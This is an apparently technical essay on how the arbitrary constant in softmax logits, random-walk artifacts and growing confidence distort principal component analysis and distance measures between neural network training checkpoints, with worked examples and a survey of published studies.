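The arbitrary constant can change which principal component comes first and what it represents. Log-probabilities and reference-class logits don't contain the constant, but each adds its own term to the variance, so their principal components can also differ from those of centered logits.

### How the variance splits

Principal component analysis usually starts from the covariance matrix of the columns, which has $NK$ rows and $NK$ columns. With few checkpoints there is a shortcut. Let $x_{t,i,k}$ be the raw logit at checkpoint $t$ for input $i$ and class $k$, after checkpoint-mean removal. The *inner-product matrix* has only one row and one column per checkpoint:

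$$G_{st} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} x_{s,i,k}\,x_{t,i,k}.$$

The Gram matrix of the mean-subtracted checkpoints has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor. Its eigenvectors give each component's *time course*, the positions of the checkpoints along that component, up to scale. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, use the Gram matrix in place of the covariance matrix to study the paths of network weights.

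Now write each entry as $x_{t,i,k} = \gamma_{t,i,k} + m_{t,i}$, where $m_{t,i}$ is the mean over the classes and $\gamma_{t,i,k}$ is the centered part. For one input, multiplying out gives

$$\sum_k (\gamma_{s,k} + m_s)(\gamma_{t,k} + m_t) = \sum_k \gamma_{s,k}\gamma_{t,k} + m_t\sum_k \gamma_{s,k} + m_s\sum_k \gamma_{t,k} + K m_s m_t.$$

The two middle terms vanish because centered logits sum to zero. Adding up over the inputs,

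$$G^{\text{raw}} = G^{\text{centered}} + K\,G^{\text{common}}, \qquad G^{\text{common}}_{st} = \sum_i m_{s,i}\,m_{t,i}.$$

The inner-product matrix of the raw logits is therefore the matrix for the centered logits, $G^{\text{centered}}$, plus $K$ times the matrix for the common components $m$. The same decomposition holds for the other outputs if $m$ is replaced by the mean log-probability for log-probabilities, or by the negative of the reference class's centered logit for reference-class logits.

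The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it can't lower the largest eigenvalue, the second largest, or any other in the ranking. The total also rises, so a component's share of the variance can go up or down.

### An example with four checkpoints

Consider an example with one picture, three classes (cat, dog and bird) and four checkpoints. The centered logits move along two perpendicular directions. Their coordinates along $(2,-1,-1)/\sqrt6$, which contrasts "cat" with the other two classes, are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Their coordinates along $(0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which contrasts "dog" with "bird", are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The common component across the four checkpoints is $\sqrt3$ times (1, −1, −1, 1).

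| Checkpoint | Centered logits (cat, dog, bird) | Common component | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.45, 1.93, 0.52 | 1.73 | 0.010, 0.796, 0.194 |
| 2 | −0.82, −0.30, 1.12 | −1.73 | 0.104, 0.175, 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.82, −1.12, 0.30 | −1.73 | 0.574, 0.083, 0.342 |
| 4 | 2.45, −0.52, −1.93 | 1.73 | 0.940, 0.048, 0.012 |

The main thing the network learns is that the picture shows a cat. Meanwhile its preference between "dog" and "bird" switches to "bird" and back again. The squared spread of each movement is the sum of its squared positions, which is 20 for the first and 4 for the second. (Many programs divide these numbers by the number of checkpoints, or by one less, which doesn't affect the shares.) Each type of output gives a different result:

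| Output | Squared spread of the components | Share of the first | What the first component follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered logits | 20, 4 | 83% | The rise of "cat" |
| Raw logits | 40, 20 | 67% | Mostly the constant |
| Log-probabilities | 20.2, 6.6, 0.03 | 75% | The rise of "cat", almost exactly |
| Reference class "cat" | 60, 4 | 94% | The rise of "cat" |
| Reference class "dog" | 32.6, 7.4 | 82% | A mixture of both movements |

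With raw logits, the constant adds $3 \times (\sqrt3)^2 \times 4 = 36$ to the total and follows the same time course as the dog–bird movement. The two therefore form a single component with a squared spread of 4 + 36 = 40, 90% of which comes from the constant. This becomes the first component, and the rise of "cat" becomes the second. In a plot of the two components, training appears to make a large excursion and return to where it began, although most of that excursion has no effect on the predictions.

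Log-probabilities keep the right order. Their additional term is the mean log-probability, which is −2.16, −1.44, −1.37 and −2.51 at the four checkpoints. It is lowest at the first and last checkpoints, where the network is most confident. It changes over time much like the dog–bird movement with the sign reversed, so most of the additional variance goes to the second component, which grows from 4 to 6.6. Unlike the constant, this term describes a real property of the predictions, but it appears in the same component as a change that has little to do with confidence.

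With "cat" as the reference, both time courses stay the same, but the squared spread of the first triples. The centered logit for "cat" is proportional to the first movement, so subtracting it from every class adds more of that movement to the other two columns. The first component then accounts for 94% of the total squared spread, which makes training look more one-dimensional than it does with centered logits.

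Using "dog" as the reference changes the time courses. The centered logit for "dog" changes in both movements, so subtracting it mixes them. Along the first component, the checkpoints now lie at −4.55, −0.28, 2.13 and 2.70. The steps between them shrink from 4.27 to 2.42 to 0.57, so learning seems to slow down. If "bird" is the reference instead, the eigenvalues are the same but the steps come in the opposite order, and learning seems to speed up. With centered logits, the steps along the first component are all equal.

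Centered logits don't favour any class in this way. *Accounting statement analysis at industry level* (2023), an introduction to compositional methods for company accounts, points out that principal components depend on which set of log-ratios an analyst chooses, and uses centered log-ratios to avoid the choice. *A Guideline for the Statistical Analysis of Compositional Data in Immunology* (2022) notes that centered log-ratios give the same components as the full set of pairwise log-ratios. This follows from the pairwise form of the Aitchison distance. Including each pair once multiplies every eigenvalue by $K$. In the example, the three pairwise differences have components with squared spreads of 60 and 12, and the first again explains 83% of the total.

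Log-odds between pairs of classes also make the components easier to interpret. For example, moving one unit along the first centered component raises the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" by $3/\sqrt6 = 1.22$ and does not change the log-odds of "dog" against "bird".

### When does drift form its own component?

The result depends on how the drift's time course relates to those of the movements that change the predictions. In the example, the constant and the dog–bird trade-off had the same time course. Suppose instead that the common component follows a multiple of (1, −3, 3, −1), which is perpendicular to both learned time courses, and again adds 36 to the total squared spread. The squared spreads are then 36, 20 and 4. The first component is pure drift, and the next two are exactly the components of the centered logits. An analyst who identifies the first as drift can discard it without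 losing any information about the predictions.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Take a single learned component with squared spread $\lambda$ and a drift that adds $\kappa$, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between their time courses. The two resulting components have squared spreads of

$$\frac{\lambda+\kappa}{2} \pm \frac12\sqrt{(\lambda-\kappa)^2 + 4\lambda\kappa\rho^2}.$$

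With $\lambda = 20$ and $\kappa = 36$, this gives 36 and 20 if the time courses are perpendicular, 48.6 and 7.4 if $\rho^2 = 0.5$, and 56 and 0 if they coincide. The first component's share rises from 64% to 87% to 100%, although the amount of drift is the same in all three cases.

Steady drift in the constant is therefore easy to overlook. Much of what a network learns also changes steadily in one direction, so the drift mostly enlarges the first component's time course without much changing its shape. If the constant in the four-checkpoint example moved in step with the rise of "cat" and again added 36 to the total squared spread, the first component would explain 93% of the variance instead of 83%. The shape of its time course would be exactly right, but 64% of its squared spread would come from the constant.

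A small drift in the common component can reverse the order of the principal components. In the original example, a swing between about +1.16 and −1.16 is enough. If the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens and the centered movements had the same squared spreads, a swing between +0.009 and −0.009 would be enough, because $G^{\text{common}}$ is multiplied by the vocabulary size $K$.

### The order of the two centerings doesn't matter

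Per-input centering and checkpoint-mean removal give the same result in either order. Let $X$ now be the output matrix before any subtraction. Removing the checkpoint means multiplies $X$ on the left by $R = I - \frac1T\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$. Per-input centering multiplies it on the right by a matrix $B$ that contains one copy of the centering matrix $C$ for each input. The two orders give $(RX)B$ and $R(XB)$, which are equal because matrix multiplication is associative. Many programs for principal component analysis remove the column means automatically, so an analyst can center each input's logits before running them.

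Analysts often rescale columns to unit variance when their units or ranges differ. *A guide to inter-joint coordination characterization for discrete movements*, which covers the method for studies of human motion, explains that columns with a small range otherwise have little influence, and that rescaling is equivalent to using the correlation matrix.

Rescaling multiplies each column by its own factor, so a shift equal for all classes becomes unequal. In the example, the factors for the raw columns are 0.397 for "cat", 0.384 for "dog" and 0.729 for "bird". With these factors held fixed, adding 1 to all three logits at one checkpoint adds those amounts to the rescaled logits. Subtracting their mean of 0.503 leaves −0.106, −0.119 and 0.225, so centering afterwards does not remove the shift. The factors also depend on the drift, because it contributes to the variance of the raw columns.

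Rescaling each class after centering keeps the constant out, but it gives every class the same total variance, which changes the components. In the example, the first component's share falls from 83% to 75%. In a language model, this rescaling would magnify tokens whose centered logits barely move. Scaling all the classes of an input by one factor commutes with centering, so the constant stays out in either order, but it still changes how much each input counts.

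### Shared and input-specific drift

With many inputs, the number of extra directions depends on how similarly the inputs' constants change over time. If every input's common component changes by the same amount $s_t$ at checkpoint $t$, then $G^{\text{common}}_{st} = N s_s s_t$. This matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, so the drift adds one direction to the output space, with a squared spread of $KN\sum_t s_t^2$. It still adds one direction if the inputs drift by different amounts or in opposite directions, as long as each input's drift is a multiple of the same time course.

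Because the raw logits add only a single direction to the centered logits, their second eigenvalue lies between the centered logits' second and first eigenvalues, their third lies between the third and second, and so on. The first eigenvalue has no such upper limit. In the example, the raw logits' second eigenvalue is 20, which equals the centered logits' first.

If the constants follow different time courses, they can add as many directions as there are inputs, up to $T - 1$. If the features stay fixed and the final layer's average row only grows longer, all inputs share one time course, ignoring any bias. If the row also turns, or the features change differently for different inputs, more directions appear.

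Constants that change independently at every checkpoint add about the same amount to every eigenvalue when there are many inputs, and they leave the time courses nearly unchanged. Suppose there are 100 checkpoints and the first centered component explains 60% of the variance. If the constants double the total variance, they spread the added variance evenly over 99 components, and the first component's share falls to about 31%. Training would look more complicated than it was, although a plot of the leading components would have almost the same shape.

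### Random walks can look like development

A constant that drifts gradually is more misleading than one that jumps around, because principal component analysis turns high-dimensional random walks into smooth curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive the shape of these curves. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular. With steps of length 1, the inner product of positions $s$ and $t$ is then about $\min(s,t)$, the number of steps they share, regardless of which random steps were taken.

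Almost every such walk therefore has the same inner-product matrix and the same components. After mean removal, for a long walk of $n$ steps, component $k$ has the time course and share

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

For a high-dimensional random walk, the first three principal components are predicted to explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. The walk moves steadily from one end of the first component to the other, while along the second it turns around halfway and comes back. Plotting the two components against each other gives a parabola, which can look like a training run that changes direction in the middle. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these predictions.

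The out-and-back pattern appears even in a walk with only four positions. If the steps are perpendicular and equal in length, the second component's time course is exactly proportional to (1, −1, −1, 1), the same as the constant's in the four-checkpoint example.

The proof requires random steps that vary in many more directions than there are steps. A drifting constant shared by all inputs doesn't meet this requirement. It varies in only one direction, so it adds a single component that follows its actual path, however irregular. Many input-specific constants can come closer. But a network computes all of them from the same weights and from internal vectors with perhaps a few thousand entries, so they are not independent, and a large probe set doesn't guarantee that the proof applies.

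Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks with a pull towards a minimum. Such a walk initially behaves like a free one, then settles at a roughly fixed distance from the minimum and wanders around it. If the pull is weaker in some directions, those directions come to dominate the principal components. Cross-entropy exerts no pull on the constant, which suggests that the constant's share could grow during long training unless something such as weight decay or z-loss limits it. This is only an analogy, because the theory concerns movements of the weights, not the outputs.

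### Centered logits can produce these curves too

Removing the constant removes its random walk, but the remaining movement can still have principal components like those of a random walk. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, the paths of its weights closely resembled a random walk, except that the first component was larger. Adding a steady drift to a random walk has this effect, because the drift dominates the first component and changes the others little. The network still learned, reaching 71% accuracy on new images, so a path can resemble a random walk even when training makes meaningful progress.

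The shares of 56%, 15% and 7% that Hoogland and colleagues obtained for a small language model are also close to the 61%, 15% and 7% that theory predicts for a high-dimensional random walk, so we can't tell organized development from such a walk using these shares alone.

Smoothness is often enough to produce wave-like components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Shinn, who found such oscillations in smooth signals and in copies of a signal shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the second case. If unit $i$ follows the signal $z(t)$ with strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$, then

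$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

Although there is only one signal, a second component appears that follows its rate of change. The same could happen if a network learned one thing at slightly different times on different probe inputs. The second component would rise while the network was learning it and fall back afterwards, so it could be mistaken for a temporary stage of development.

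Some columns may wander while others do not. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulated 100 unrelated variables, some of which had no fixed level to return to. With 100 observations, the first three components still seemed to explain 38% of the variance.

*The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post about the same effect, describes how its author and a colleague sampled network weights at random. The first two principal components traced an orderly curve, so they initially concluded that the sampler had a hidden bias, although all their other measurements indicated that it was unbiased. One commenter warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing every such curve, since a turning point can coincide with a real transition.

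Another commenter proposes shuffling the data to see which eigenvalues could arise by chance. Shuffling each column separately is a poor test here, because it destroys the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints. An ordinary random walk would then pass as a significant finding. (Shuffling whole checkpoints doesn't change the eigenvalues at all.) A better comparison is a random walk with the same step lengths. If $\ell_r$ is the distance between checkpoints $r$ and $r+1$, and the steps are perpendicular, the inner product of positions $s$ and $t$, measured from the first checkpoint, is

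$$\sum_{r<\min(s,t)} \ell_r^2.$$

The analyst removes the mean from this matrix and computes its eigenvalues and time courses. For the centered logits in the four-checkpoint example, the squared step lengths are 8, 4 and 8. The components of the matching walk explain 65%, 25% and 10% of the variance, compared with 83% and 17% for the actual data. The walk's second component also follows (1, −1, −1, 1), so the turn in the data's second component is not evidence that the network changed how it learns.

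Independent measurements are more convincing. Carroll and colleagues say that turning points in such plots are not necessarily meaningful and should ideally be backed by other evidence. They interpreted the turns in their own plots only because they matched changes in the networks' loss on a different kind of data.

They also found that the spacing of the checkpoints matters. They had saved 2,203 checkpoints per run, some at equal intervals and others at logarithmic ones, which are dense early in training and sparse later. The logarithmic checkpoints alone gave similar components to the full set, but the equally spaced ones alone gave fairly different results. Every checkpoint has the same weight in the analysis, so the spacing determines which phases of training count most.

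The checkpoint spacing also affects how much the constant contributes to the variance. Suppose the constant jumps once by an amount $a$, halfway through 150,000 steps. With equal spacing, half the checkpoints come after the jump, so the jump adds $0.25a^2$ to the variance of each column. With logarithmic spacing, only about 6% do, so it adds $0.055a^2$.

### Measuring the constant's share

The split of the inner-product matrix leads to a simple check. After checkpoint-mean removal, the constant's share of the total variance in raw logits is

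$$\frac{K\sum_{t,i} m_{t,i}^2}{\sum_{t,i,k} x_{t,i,k}^2}.$$

A similar share exists for each component. A component's *loadings* are the entries of its direction in output space, one per column, scaled so that their squares sum to one. If $\bar v_i$ is the mean of the loadings for input $i$ over its $K$ classes, the part of the squared loadings that lies in the common component is

$$K\sum_i \bar v_i^2.$$

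In the example, the first component of the raw logits has loadings of 0.548 for "cat", 0.771 for "dog" and 0.324 for "bird". Their mean is 0.548, and $3 \times 0.548^2$ is 0.90, the 90% found earlier. The same calculation works for the other outputs:

| Output | Share of total variance | Share of first component | Share of second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered logits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw logits | 60% | 90% | 0% |
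| Log-probabilities | 10% | 1% | 39% |
| Reference class "cat" | 63% | 67% | 0% |
| Reference class "dog" | 40% | 44% | 23% |

The share measures the arbitrary constant only in the row for raw logits. For log-probabilities it measures changes in the mean log-probability, and for reference-class logits it measures how much the reference class moved.

With log-probabilities, the common component accounts for only 10% of the total variance but 39% of the second principal component, so a low share of the total doesn't rule out a large share of a single one. It is worth calculating the share for every plotted principal component, then repeating the analysis with centered logits and comparing the time courses.

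## Is removing the constant enough to make distances meaningful?

Removing the constant ensures that checkpoints with equal predictions are at distance zero, but a large centered distance can still come from a negligible change in the predictions. One reason is that networks can keep becoming more confident long after they have learned to classify the training data. Another is that the centered distance gives improbable classes as much weight as probable ones.

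### Confidence can keep growing

Unlike adding a constant, multiplying all of an input's logits by a number above 1 makes the prediction more confident. If the network already classifies the input correctly, this always lowers the loss. A network that classifies every training input correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss forever by scaling up its logits.

The growth slows because the gradient shrinks. With two classes, let $g$ be the correct class's logit minus the other's. Once $g$ is large, the slope of the loss has magnitude of about $e^{-g}$. If $g$ grows at that rate, then $dg/dt = e^{-g}$, which gives $g = \log t$ up to a constant shift in $t$.

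Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this logarithmic growth for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. It holds for almost all *separable* datasets, those for which some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. The loss falls as $1/t$.

If the lead is exactly $\log t$, each hundredfold increase in training time adds the same centered distance, while the KL divergence collapses:

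| Training steps | Probability of the correct class | Centered distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0.5 to 0.990 | 3.26 | 1.62 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 0.990 to 0.9999 | 3.26 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.9999 to 0.999999 | 3.26 | 0.00036 |

With logarithmically spaced checkpoints, the network would seem to learn at a constant rate forever.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the length of its last layer's weights grew from 20.3 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images barely changed, from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because the network also became more confident in its mistakes. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the same effect, in which large logits bring the top probability close to 1 for correct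 and incorrect predictions alike. Growth in scale can therefore change the loss a lot while barely affecting accuracy.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that scaling up the logits can dominate late training. They trained small networks without regularization on tasks such as modular addition. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the gradients aligned strongly with the direction that only scales up the logits.

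The logarithmic law doesn't hold for every training run. Liu and colleagues note that the logits of unregularized networks often grow much faster in practice, which they attribute to rounding errors. With Adam and weight decay, growth can instead stop at a level that depends on $\epsilon$, a small number Adam adds to the denominator of each step. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measured the log-odds of the correct class against all the others combined, using a version of the loss that avoids the rounding errors. Once the gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, Adam's steps shrink too, and weight decay can balance them. The log-odds should then settle near $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

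On addition modulo 31, the final log-odds were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-16}$, close to the predicted 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. Test accuracy was at least 99% in all three cases. If the 30 wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, the centered logits of the networks trained with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ are 18.6 apart on every input, although the KL divergence is only about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Without weight decay, the log-odds kept rising. Barron and colleagues say such extreme values are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

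The loss function also matters, because label smoothing makes the optimal gaps between the correct class's logit and the others finite instead of infinite. For targets of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the optimal gap is $\log 18 = 2.89$. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) shows that, in linear classifiers, label smoothing and similar penalties make the logits cluster around finite targets.

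The softmax temperature also changes the scale of the logits. At a temperature of 10, the network needs logits ten times as large as at a temperature of 1 to make the same predictions. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier at a high temperature and observed that its logits grew rapidly. Before comparing runs with different temperatures, one should divide each run's logits by its temperature.

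### Separating scale from direction

A simple calculation shows how much of a centered distance comes from overall scale. Let $y_s$ and $y_t$ be two checkpoints' centered logits on the whole probe set, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Then

$$\lVert y_s - y_t\rVert^2 = \big(\lVert y_s\rVert - \lVert y_t\rVert\big)^2 + 2\,\lVert y_s\rVert\,\lVert y_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

The first term comes from the change in length and the second from the change in direction. Doubling checkpoint A's centered logits from 1, 0, −1 to 2, 0, −2 gives a squared distance of 2, all from the first term. Checkpoints A and C have centered logits of equal length, so their squared distance of 8 comes entirely from the second term.

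Dividing each row by its length would remove the first term, but also information about confidence. The split is also incomplete, because a network can become more confident on some inputs than on others, which changes the direction even if every top prediction stays the same.

A small change in direction can still be important. *BUMP* (2026) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers whose logits are approximately constant multiples of each other, yet one performs better. A constant factor can't change any predicted label, so the improvement must come from the small remaining difference.

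### Weighting classes by their probability

The KL divergence gives more weight to probable classes. To see how, let $\delta$ be a change in an input's logits that turns the prediction $p$ into $p'$. Each log-probability changes by $\delta_k$ minus the change in the log-partition, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, p') = \log\Big(\sum_k p_k e^{\delta_k}\Big) - \sum_k p_k\delta_k.$$

This formula is exact. For small changes, expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order gives

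$$\mathrm{KL}(p,p') \approx \frac12\Big[\sum_k p_k\delta_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k\delta_k\Big)^2\Big] = \frac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

Here $\operatorname{diag}(p)$ is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. The expression in brackets is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability.

The matrix $F$ ignores the arbitrary constant without any centering. Multiplying it by the vector of ones gives

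$$F\mathbf 1 = p - p\,(p^\top\mathbf 1) = p - p = 0,$$

because the probabilities sum to one. No other direction has this property. A variance is zero only if all the values are equal, and softmax gives every class some probability.

Writing both measures as sums over pairs of classes shows the difference in weights:

$$\delta^\top F\,\delta = \sum_{i<j} p_i p_j(\delta_i-\delta_j)^2, \qquad \lVert C\delta\rVert^2 = \frac1K\sum_{i<j}(\delta_i-\delta_j)^2.$$

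Take a picture for which a network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.49 each, and "bird" and "fish" 0.01 each:

| Change in the logits (cat, dog, bird, fish) | Squared centered distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.0049 |
| 0, 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The changes in the second and third rows have the same centered distance, but the change between the two likely classes has a KL divergence 49 times as large. In the last row, the logits of both likely classes rise relative to those of the unlikely ones. This has little effect on the distribution because the likely classes already have 98% of the probability.

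If all $K$ classes are equally probable, $F$ equals $C/K$, so for small logit changes the KL divergence is approximately the squared centered distance divided by $2K$. As the prediction becomes more concentrated, the two measures can differ by more than a constant factor.

The approximation is less accurate for large changes. From checkpoint A to C it gives 0.85, while the true KL divergence is 1.15. The weights also depend on the prediction, so they change during training. Ordinary principal component analysis needs the same weights for every checkpoint. An analyst could fix $p$ for each input, for example at the average prediction over all checkpoints, and replace each logit with

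$$\sqrt{p_k}\,\Big(z_k - \sum_j p_j z_j\Big).$$

Squared Euclidean distances between these numbers equal $\delta^\top F\,\delta$, with $F$ computed at the fixed $p$, so a constant added to every logit cancels. But the fixed weights understate changes among classes that are probable at only a few checkpoints.

### Small logit changes that alter predictions

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows how far the two measures can diverge in language models. The *unembedding* is the final layer's weight matrix, which turns the internal vector $h$ into logits. Its *singular directions* are perpendicular directions in the space of internal vectors, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Xu removed the common component first, so amplification here refers to the effect on centered logits.

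The experiment used ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B and seven Pythia models, and 1,024 documents of 128 tokens each. For each document, Xu replaced the part of the internal vector in the 5% of directions with the least amplification with its average over 512 other documents. For comparison, Xu made random changes of the same length.

The changes along the least amplified directions had a squared centered distance 0.09 to 0.29 times that of the random changes, but their KL divergence was several times as large. They also replaced the most probable token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes. Per unit of squared centered distance, the local form of their KL divergence was 12 to 38 times that of the random changes.

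Xu traces this to the most plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" may be likely, and a small change in the difference between their logits can decide which is more probable. In these models, the two most probable tokens differ unusually strongly along directions where the vocabulary as a whole varies little. Changes in those two tokens' probabilities accounted for 85% to 99% of the extra KL divergence.

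Flattening the predictions is a good test of this explanation. When Xu divided the logits by 8 before softmax, the KL divergence of the changes fell from several times that of the random changes to between 0.09 and 0.30 times that value, almost exactly the ratio for squared centered distances. The formula for $F$ predicts this agreement when probability is spread over many tokens.

For most of the other directions, the KL divergence per unit of squared centered distance stayed within about a factor of two of its value for random changes. The increase in loss was concentrated in a small share of documents, and the median document showed almost no increase. The experiment shows that a component with a small share of the variance in centered logits can have a large effect on the predictions. Because Xu altered finished models, it doesn't show how much of the movement between checkpoints occurs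 along the least amplified directions.

### Distances between probabilities

Another option is to compare the probabilities themselves. No centering is needed, because the constant has already cancelled in the softmax. Two common measures start from the overlap between the predictions $p$ and $q$, which is 1 if they are identical:

$$b = \sum_k\sqrt{p_k q_k}.$$

The *Hellinger distance* is $\sqrt{1-b}$, and the *Bhattacharyya distance* is $-\log b$. For checkpoints A and C, the overlap is 0.734, so the distances are 0.516 and 0.309. (Definitions of the Hellinger distance vary by a constant factor, and some authors use its square.)

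Because a distribution's probabilities sum to one, their square roots form a vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. The Hellinger distance between two distributions is the straight-line distance between their points, divided by $\sqrt2$. Ordinary principal component analysis therefore works directly on a table of these square roots.

For small changes, the squared Hellinger distance and the Bhattacharyya distance are both about a quarter of the KL divergence, so they too give little weight to improbable classes and are insensitive to growing confidence. In the earlier table, training time grows a hundredfold in each of three stretches. The Hellinger distance between the start and end of a stretch falls from 0.475 to 0.063 to 0.006, while the centered distance is 3.26 each time.

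The same insensitivity can hide learning. If a network raises a rare word's probability from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, its loss on that word falls by 9.2. But if the other words lose probability proportionally, the Hellinger distance between the old and new distributions is only about 0.007. An analysis based on this distance could miss the early stages of learning rare words.

The Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so it barely grows when two networks that already disagree confidently become far more confident. Suppose one checkpoint gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, and another gives the reverse. Their Hellinger distance is 0.895. If the probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.0001 instead, it is 0.990. The Bhattacharyya distance has no upper limit, and it rises from 1.61 to 3.91 over the same change.

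The limit is a bigger problem when an analysis treats the predictions on all inputs as one joint distribution. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, note that the Hellinger distance then saturates quickly because the overlaps multiply. With 1,000 inputs, the joint overlap is 0.00004 if each overlap is 0.99, and about two in a billion if each is 0.98. The joint Hellinger distance is practically 1 in both cases. The Bhattacharyya distance avoids this problem because its logarithm turns the product into a sum. Its average per input is 0.010 in the first case and 0.020 in the second. Averaging squared Hellinger distances over the inputs also works.

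Low precision can lose further information. Barron and colleagues calculate that, in the common 16-bit training format, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its log-odds exceed about 5.5. It is therefore safer to save the logits and compute the probabilities later.

### The case for keeping the constant

Centering discards information that can help diagnose a training run. For example, it removes the mean logit, which would show the runaway drift that Liu and colleagues found before sudden jumps in the loss. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) links very large logits both to fast spikes, from which the loss recovers, and to slower, lasting divergence.

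Stollenwerk and colleagues note that μ-centering keeps the mean logit at zero by construction but leaves the spread of the logits unchanged. A mean near zero therefore doesn't prove that training is healthy, and an analyst looking for numerical problems should also check the spread.

The constant can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. Some researchers use a classifier's log-partition as a score and treat a low value as a sign that the input differs from the training data. Softmax probabilities can't provide this score, because logits of 7, 6, 5 and 2, 1, 0 give the same probabilities but log-partitions of 7.4 and 2.4.

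Cross-entropy training alone doesn't determine the score, though. Suppose the first set of logits comes from a familiar picture and the second from an unfamiliar one. Suppose also that the first entries of their internal vectors are 10 and 1. Subtracting the vector $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ from every row of the final layer leaves all predictions unchanged but lowers the log-partitions to −2.6 and 1.4, so the unfamiliar picture now has the higher score. The score may still work well for a particular network, but this has to be tested, and a threshold chosen at one checkpoint may fail at another.

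These uses justify recording the constant and plotting it separately, but not leaving it in the distances, where its squared change counts once for every class. Plotting both the mean logit and the log-partition is best, because the log-partition also changes with confidence. When the logits go from 1, 0, −1 to 2, 0, −2, the mean stays at 0 but the log-partition rises from 1.41 to 2.14. If both rise by the same amount, the mean log-probability hasn't changed, which suggests that the constant has drifted.

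## Which outputs have published checkpoint studies used?

Published studies have compared checkpoints using raw logits, centered logits, log-probabilities and probabilities. The arbitrary constant can distort only the raw logits. Hoogland and colleagues computed a language model's principal components from raw logits and mentioned no per-input centering. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) centered the logits of the language model Pythia-70M but mentioned no centering for most tests on smaller networks. Kishino and colleagues used the log-likelihoods of texts. Olsson and colleagues used losses on single tokens in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, and Mao and colleagues used the probabilities of image classifiers. Carroll and colleagues studied regression networks, which have no softmax at the output.

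| Study | Networks | Numbers recorded at each checkpoint | Can the constant enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | Language model, 3.4 million weights | One raw logit at each of 10,000 positions | Yes |
| Honarvar | Small transformers | All 10 to 20 logits per sequence | Yes, unless centered |
| Honarvar | Pythia-70M | All 50,304 logits per text, centered | No |
| Olsson and colleagues | Language models, up to 13 billion weights | Loss on one token per text | No |
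| Kishino and colleagues | Pythia, 410 million to 6.9 billion weights | Log-likelihood of each of 10,000 texts | No |
| Mao and colleagues | Many image classifiers | All class probabilities per image | No |
| Carroll and colleagues | Regression transformers | 16 predictions for each of 512 sequences | There is none |

### One raw logit per position

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens for 50,000 steps. They chose 10,000 positions, each in a different text, and recorded one logit per position at every checkpoint. Each row of their output matrix therefore has 10,000 numbers, instead of the 50 million needed for the full vocabulary. They don't state which token each logit belongs to, but their interpretation implies that it is the next token in the text.

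Nobody can center these logits afterwards, because the mean over the vocabulary is missing. The constant also acts differently here than in a full set of logits. If the token's centered logit changes by $\gamma$ and the common component by $\Delta m$, the squared change in the recorded logit is

$$(\gamma + \Delta m)^2 = \gamma^2 + 2\gamma\,\Delta m + (\Delta m)^2.$$

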